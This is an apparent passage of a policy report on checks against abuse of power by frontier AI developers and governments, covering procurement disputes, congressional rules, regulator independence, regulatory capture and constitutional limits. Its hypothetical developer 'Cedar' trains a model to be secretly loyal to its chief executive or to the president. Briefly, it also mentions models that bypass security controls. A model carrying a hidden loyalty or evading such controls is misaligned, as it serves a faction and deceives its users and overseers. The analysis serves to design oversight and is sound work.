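The Accord and the Pentagon dispute both show how much a government can obtain from a developer without a new law. Officials asked for more safeguards in the Accord and fewer in the dispute, where they had more leverage.

The contract was a minor part of the government's leverage, worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, because contractors would drop Claude to protect their own government work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. A developer with less money, or one less certain of its principles, would probably have signed.

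Procurement can also shape the political slant of a model's answers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using AI with "ideological biases or social agendas". Officials could use such an order to insist on neutral models, but partisan officials could also use it to demand models that favour the president. Companies that sell the same version of a model to everyone might then change it for the public as well.

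None of these terms is permanent. Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard condition by memorandum, and a successor could use another memorandum to delete it or to require that models refuse illegal orders. Each administration could then change the limits on the most powerful AI systems in government to suit itself.

The timing of the Accord also raises doubt about how voluntary it was. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in Washington, when it badly needed better relations with the government. There is no evidence that officials pressed the company to sign, and its leaders had long supported outside audits. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company made a promise freely or out of caution when the same administration can ruin it for refusing.

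### What Congress could require of the government

The frontier AI laws and bills would have made little difference to the dispute, partly because they exclude lawful federal activity. A statute aimed at the executive would need to start by limiting what the government itself may do. Congress could forbid agencies to use AI to compile profiles of Americans in bulk without a warrant, and require a named officer to approve any lethal attack that an AI system proposes. It could also require models that the government uses to refuse clearly illegal orders. Such a law would largely end the argument about private vetoes, since elected representatives would set the limits and every supplier would be equally bound by them.

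Military officials would object that rivals will not accept similar limits and that some decisions must be made faster than people can make them. The second objection is sound for some defences. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and a sensible law would exempt them. The objection is much less persuasive for attacks on people, and it does not apply to surveillance.

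Buying from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends, protects the government against one company's hidden loyalty, but it does not protect the public against the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. When suppliers compete on terms, the least scrupulous one has an advantage. A law requiring several suppliers should therefore set the same minimum limits for all of them. It should also let the government refuse to buy from a company but not interfere with that company's other customers.

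Congress already requires reports on designations, but an incomplete report does not stop a designation from taking effect. Under section 3252, the secretary must notify congressional committees of a designation, explain the risk, and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any alternative he had considered, and the designation took effect anyway. A better rule would cancel a designation automatically after 30 days unless the committees had received a complete explanation.

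Reports should cover private agreements too. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the text of its international agreements, including secret ones. Congress could require the same for agreements with frontier developers. Under such a rule, at least some legislators would have received the confidential framework on model reviews.

Judicial review was quick in this dispute, with both courts deciding within 30 days whether to suspend the measures. The problem was that the law left the secretary too much freedom. Congress could define a supply-chain risk more narrowly, requiring evidence of intent to sabotage and excluding an open refusal to sell on particular terms. It could also tighten the exception that lets an agency act first and hear the company later. That exception is for urgent threats, which is hard to reconcile with using the product for six more months.

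Even a well-written law has limits, because judges are reluctant to overrule the military during a conflict, and a leader who wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to claim there was one.

### Whether a regulator can be independent of the president

An independent regulator could apply these rules more steadily than officials who serve the president. For most of the past century, Congress made regulators independent by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for good reason. The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy differences. The ruling covered members of expert commissions, and Senator Sanders's bill would give its commissioners the same protection.

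The court has since moved a long way towards the president:

- In 2010 it struck down the double protection of the PCAOB, the audit regulator created after Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the president was understood to face limits on dismissing the commissioners.
- In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 2021 it applied the same rule to a housing finance agency.
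- In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. In December that year it heard arguments on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most of the justices sounded sympathetic to the president.

Supporters of this change make an argument much like Hegseth's. The Constitution gives executive power to an elected president, and voters cannot hold him responsible for officials he does not control. An independent AI regulator could also come to serve the companies it oversees, and no elected official would be able to replace its leaders.

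Even if part of the 1935 rule survives, Congress would be unwise to make an AI regulator's independence depend on it. The president could almost certainly fire a single head, like the Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act, at will. A commission modelled on the Federal Reserve might do better, because the court's order of May 2025 treated the Fed as a special case. But the court based this on the Fed's resemblance to the early national banks, and it would be hard to argue the same for an AI commission.

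Requiring the president to explain a dismissal is a weaker protection. The law already requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

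Giving some of this oversight to people whom the president cannot dismiss would be safer. State attorneys general could enforce the rules on developers, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could inspect how agencies use AI. The president alone cannot remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the office could not fine a developer or block a model. It could still tell legislators which agencies had removed a model's safeguards and who had ordered them to do so.

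## External regulation and internal safeguards compared

Officials who answer to the president may be well placed to stop a company's chief executive, but they are badly placed to stop the president. The company's own board may be in a better position to stop the president than to stop its chief executive. These differences are easier to see when we compare how each law and arrangement would work against the same abuse of power, first by a chief executive and then by a president.

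### A secret loyalty inside one company

Suppose the chief executive of Cedar, the hypothetical developer, tells two trusted engineers to train a new model to be secretly loyal to him. Only Cedar's staff use the model, which writes code and helps train later models. It has not harmed anyone yet, and Cedar's published safety framework doesn't mention secret loyalties. The table assumes that each law or arrangement applies to Cedar, even those that are still proposals.

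| | Is the order forbidden? | Who else might learn of it? | Who could stop it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI safety laws | Only if it breaks Cedar's own framework | Officials, if an engineer reports it; in Illinois, perhaps an auditor | An attorney general, by suing for a fine | Months or years |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Only if it breaks the framework | A licensed verifier with access to staff and records | A court if the framework forbids it; the Commerce Secretary if catastrophe is imminent | Up to six months for a report |
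| Yearly certificate and audit, as for company accounts | Lying about it is a crime | The auditor, or subordinates who must also sign | The board; prosecutors afterwards | Up to a year |
| EU AI Act | Not expressly | The European Commission, if it asks | The Commission, but only in Europe | Months |
| OpenAI's agreements with two states | Probably, as a security matter | The foundation's safety committee, if staff tell it | The foundation; a court | Days once the foundation knows |
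| Anthropic's trust | Not expressly | The trustees, if staff tell them | Directors whom the trust appoints | Days once the trustees know |
| Jayapal's federal charter | Lying about it may be perjury | The safety officer or federal inspectors | Federal inspectors, by ordering a shutdown | Up to three months for a certificate |
| White House Accord | No | An auditor whom Cedar chooses | Nobody | No deadline |

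No law or arrangement in the table expressly bans secret loyalties. California's law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Ordinary company law comes closer to a ban. A chief executive owes the company a duty of loyalty, and secretly using one of its main assets for personal ends would very likely breach that duty. But only the board or the shareholders can enforce it, and they would first have to discover the breach.

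If Cedar's framework included a sentence prohibiting secret loyalties, the order would violate the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which require large developers to follow their own frameworks. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the federal Attorney General or the attorney general of a participating state could then ask a court for an injunction without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. Cedar's chief executive has a strong incentive to leave out this prohibition, so legislators would have to require it.

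Without that sentence, the FRONTIER Act could leave the government aware of the loyalty but unable to shut the model down. An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which a model that has done nothing yet is unlikely to pose. Discovery could also be slow. If the verifier reported every six months, nearly seven months could pass before it gave its opinion on Cedar's response. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time if the risk has changed significantly. A tip from an engineer might well prompt one, though the July text would not protect that engineer's job.

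The European Commission has the strongest right to examine a model, but it could probably do little about a model that Cedar uses only in California.

### When the president gives the order

Now suppose the president privately asks Cedar's chief executive to make the model loyal to the president instead. The chief executive agrees, hoping for government contracts.

The federal safeguards weaken most. Cedar's verifier might still find the loyalty, but it would report to a department that could revoke the verifier's licence and whose Secretary the president can dismiss. State attorneys general could sue instead under the FRONTIER Act, but if the federal Attorney General sues first, no state may sue Cedar over the same violations while that case continues. If a state sues first, a federal suit puts the state's case on hold. A loyal Attorney General could therefore file a weak case and let it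 drag on. Congress could prevent this by letting both cases proceed at the same time.

Criminal penalties would also be much less effective. The president could pardon an executive who had signed a false federal certificate, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. A certificate under state law would be a stronger safeguard, because a president cannot pardon state crimes. Under Jayapal's plan, the inspectors with the power to shut the model down would probably answer to the person who had corrupted it. The White House Accord would offer no protection, since its task force works for the president.

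The answers for the state laws and the EU's AI Act hardly change, because the president does not control the people who enforce them. Both have exceptions he could try to use. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and the AI Act exempts systems used solely for defence or national security.

Whether OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can help resist a president's demands depends on the chief executive. A chief executive who refuses them can turn to the board for support, and Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's terms. If the chief executive agrees to the demands, the trustees are no better informed than they would be if the chief executive were acting alone, and the government may punish the company if they remove him. Internal safeguards are therefore more useful against a president than against a chief executive, unless the two are working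 together.

### What insiders and outsiders each do better

Company staff usually learn of a danger first. The people who devised licensed verification wrote in the Washington Examiner that outsiders depend almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. But a company's own directors can also miss a danger, as Enron's did. Enron set up entities to protect it if its share price fell, but funded them with its own shares, so the protection would lose its value when the company needed it. Strine thinks the board would have seen the flaw if it had made managers explain how the arrangement worked.

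Regulators and boards both rely on staff who will speak up. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with requiring a secure reporting channel and notices informing employees of their rights. Those measures help only while there are employees to witness abuse, so rules that rely on staff reports should also require records of each training run.

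Companies have more expertise than regulators, but regulators can draw on some of it. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensed verifiers partly because detailed technical standards in a statute would go out of date. But most people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer or may want to, which could compromise their independence.

Internal bodies can act within days, while courts can take weeks or years. A judge suspended some of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within 17 days, but Musk's case against OpenAI took almost two years to reach a verdict. Internal bodies' speed also makes their safeguards easier to remove. Anthropic's board could drop the promise to pause without a public hearing or a waiting period.

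Overseers who answer to different people are worth having even if their work overlaps, because no overseer is independent of everyone. A chief executive can put pressure on a safety officer but cannot dismiss a state attorney general, and a president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary but not a trustee.

Law usually lasts longer than company policy. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, while the legal separation of commercial and investment banks lasted more than 60. But legislators can weaken statutes quickly under pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the EU has already agreed to pare back its AI Act.

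A company is most likely to abandon its internal safeguards when they require it to give up revenue. Regulation adds little burden when it copies what companies already do. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the companies that California's law covers were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). The law still prevents those companies from quietly stopping, but it places a greater burden on newcomers than on the companies whose practices it copied.

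### Regulatory capture and the cost of entry

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, can happen without bribery. Companies supply much of the regulator's information and often hire its staff when they leave. Each company has a lot at stake in a rule, while most people have too little at stake to follow the details. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

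The history of American transport regulation strongly supports his argument. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to scheduled air routes, received 79 applications from companies wanting to start an airline and approved none. After Congress loosened the licensing of trucking companies in 1980, the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years.

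Rules can favour large companies even when they don't require a licence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites just after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and because they tended to drop the smaller ones, concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

Regulatory capture can also lead to deaths. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Any system in which private verifiers do the regulator's work could fail in a similar way, especially if the developer pays them.

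The transport cases are most relevant to Jayapal's charters, because a body that grants charters decides who may compete. They are less relevant to audits, which any company above the threshold must undergo but do not limit the number of companies.

OpenAI revived the argument over regulation in September 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reports. It also wanted developers to monitor models for misalignment, test for it before release and promptly report any models that bypassed security controls.

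A sceptical reading is that OpenAI wants to turn its existing practices into a minimum standard that a smaller rival would need a new department to meet. The Next Web notes that a well-resourced developer already does everything on the list, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, also warns that regulation could cement the dominance of large companies.

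On a favourable reading, the rules would restrain OpenAI too. The duty to report models that get around security controls would cover the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company. OpenAI also supported four California bills, including one on auditor standards, and the governor signed two of them. A company can want both safer AI and an advantage over its rivals, so its motives are a poor guide to whether Congress should adopt the rules. The burden each rule would place on new companies is a better guide.

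Size thresholds keep that cost low. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer needs no compliance audit until it has spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Three yearly audits at $1 million each would add 0.3% to that spending, which would hardly deter a developer that could raise $1 billion. The duties that apply below the threshold are mostly reports on new models and serious incidents.

Thresholds do not stop large companies from influencing the rules. The Under Secretary must review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds every two years but can only raise them, so companies just above a threshold could lobby at each review for an increase that would exempt them. Secrecy makes such influence harder to detect. According to The Next Web, the confidential federal framework for reviewing models is known mainly to the established companies.

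Two proposals address the causes of capture more directly. A bill in the New York State Assembly would let the state bar verifiers' employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave the verifier. Strine wants companies to spend on politics only under a plan that a large majority of shareholders has approved, and never on partisan committees. His rule would not affect Brockman's donations, which come from Brockman's own fortune.

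### Constitutional limits on licences and disclosure

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. Requiring a licence to release an AI model raises this problem only if the model counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it does.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them, but not a model's weights, which only instruct a machine. They rely partly on a 1990s case about encryption software, in which an appeals court drew a similar line between code that people read and code that only computers use. That ruling does not bind other courts. Critics reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can separate the machine from the expression. Safety training can also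 shift a model's political slant, which makes a mandatory safety test look more like censorship.

Even if models are speech, a licensing system can be lawful with adequate safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Jayapal's plan would need all four because it requires approval before the release of high-risk systems.

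The FRONTIER Act does not license models, but its emergency orders could have the same effect as refusing a licence. The act defines the danger fairly precisely, gives the Secretary 30 days to decide a company's challenge, and requires the Secretary to prove the case at a hearing. Its weak point is access to a court. Before a final order, a company can argue in court that the act itself is unconstitutional, but the text may not let the company argue that the Secretary used a valid law to punish its speech. This omission matters because Anthropic made that kind of claim against the Pentagon.

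If a court saw safety tests as restrictions on particular content, the government would have to show that they served a compelling interest and were narrowly tailored to it. This is difficult but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. A ban on secret loyalties should be easier to defend, because it targets deception and leaves developers free to build models with any openly stated views.

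Laws that make companies publish information raise another problem, because they compel speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

- The most lenient allows a state to require disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", if they reasonably relate to a substantial public interest.
- The intermediate standard asks whether the law directly advances such an interest and demands no more than necessary.
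- Strict scrutiny requires narrow tailoring to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.

Elon Musk's company xAI is testing these standards by challenging a California law that requires summaries of training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but he applied the intermediate standard and warned that xAI might still win. xAI has appealed. According to Swift (2026), xAI compares the required information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of the law compare it to a list of ingredients. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI also argues the law destroys the value of its trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports California.

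Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation thought such a ruling was unlikely but could be very damaging. The safety laws may be more vulnerable than the law xAI is challenging, because a safety framework contains judgements as well as facts. The same appeals court has already blocked a California law that made online services give opinions about their risks to children. In a separate case, however, it suggested that a state could make social media companies disclose their existing policies, which is part of what a safety framework does.

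Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. That advice suits laws against abuses of power fairly well, because such laws can require factual disclosures, such as a list of everyone who can use a model without safeguards or a statement that the company has trained no secret loyalty into it. Requiring an essay on whether the company threatens democracy would be much harder to defend in court, and the essay would be much less useful.

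The Supreme Court has also limited inspectors' powers, holding in 2015 that businesses must generally have a chance to challenge an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. It named only four industries it had treated as exceptions: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. A law could still permit surprise visits to AI companies if inspectors first obtained a warrant, which for a routine inspection does not require evidence of wrongdoing.

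### Combining internal duties with outside inspection

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that companies write their own detailed rules, which a regulator would approve, inspect and enforce as law. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. Insiders supply the expertise, and the law stops them from ignoring the rules they write. As with Cedar's framework, however, a company can leave out the dangers it does not want to discuss.

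Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted to give a public interest group the same information as the regulator and the same right to sue. If the regulator were captured, the group could act instead. This would help greatly when a president gives the order, since he could not dismiss the group. But companies would object to sharing trade secrets with campaigners, and someone would have to choose the group. A panel of state attorneys general could do so without giving the president a say.

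The American nuclear industry has combined self-regulation with federal oversight since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plant operators set up a body that inspects and privately rates their plants, while a federal regulator keeps its own inspectors on site. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, so operators have good reason to discipline careless peers. AI developers have less of that incentive, because a rival's disgrace may also bring them customers. Two layers of inspection can still miss the same danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which both sets of inspectors had missed for years.

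Strine would strengthen the employees' side by turning the board committee that sets executives' pay into one that covers the whole workforce and hears its concerns. An engineer at Cedar could then take concerns to directors without going through the chief executive. The committee would need some members the chief executive had not chosen, and the law would still have to protect engineers who went to a regulator instead.

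Other scholars want AI systems themselves to act as a check. *Law-Following AI* argues that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they serve only as far as the law allows, and should refuse illegal orders. This would replace some of the protection provided by officials and soldiers who are reluctant to carry out such orders. It would offer less protection against a leader who could change the law, or against actions that are dangerous but legal.

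*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI as a fourth power in society beside the people, the state and companies, and proposes a federal system of checks and balances among the four. The idea rightly draws attention to how AI can shift power from one institution to another. But AI can balance the other three only if it is not secretly working for one of them. Cedar's model would look like a separate power while adding to the power of Cedar's chief executive.

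Both proposals therefore depend on someone outside the company checking how developers train their models. Until such checks can reliably find a hidden loyalty, an AI system's refusal to obey illegal orders is a useful extra protection, but it does not justify removing the people who could also refuse those orders.
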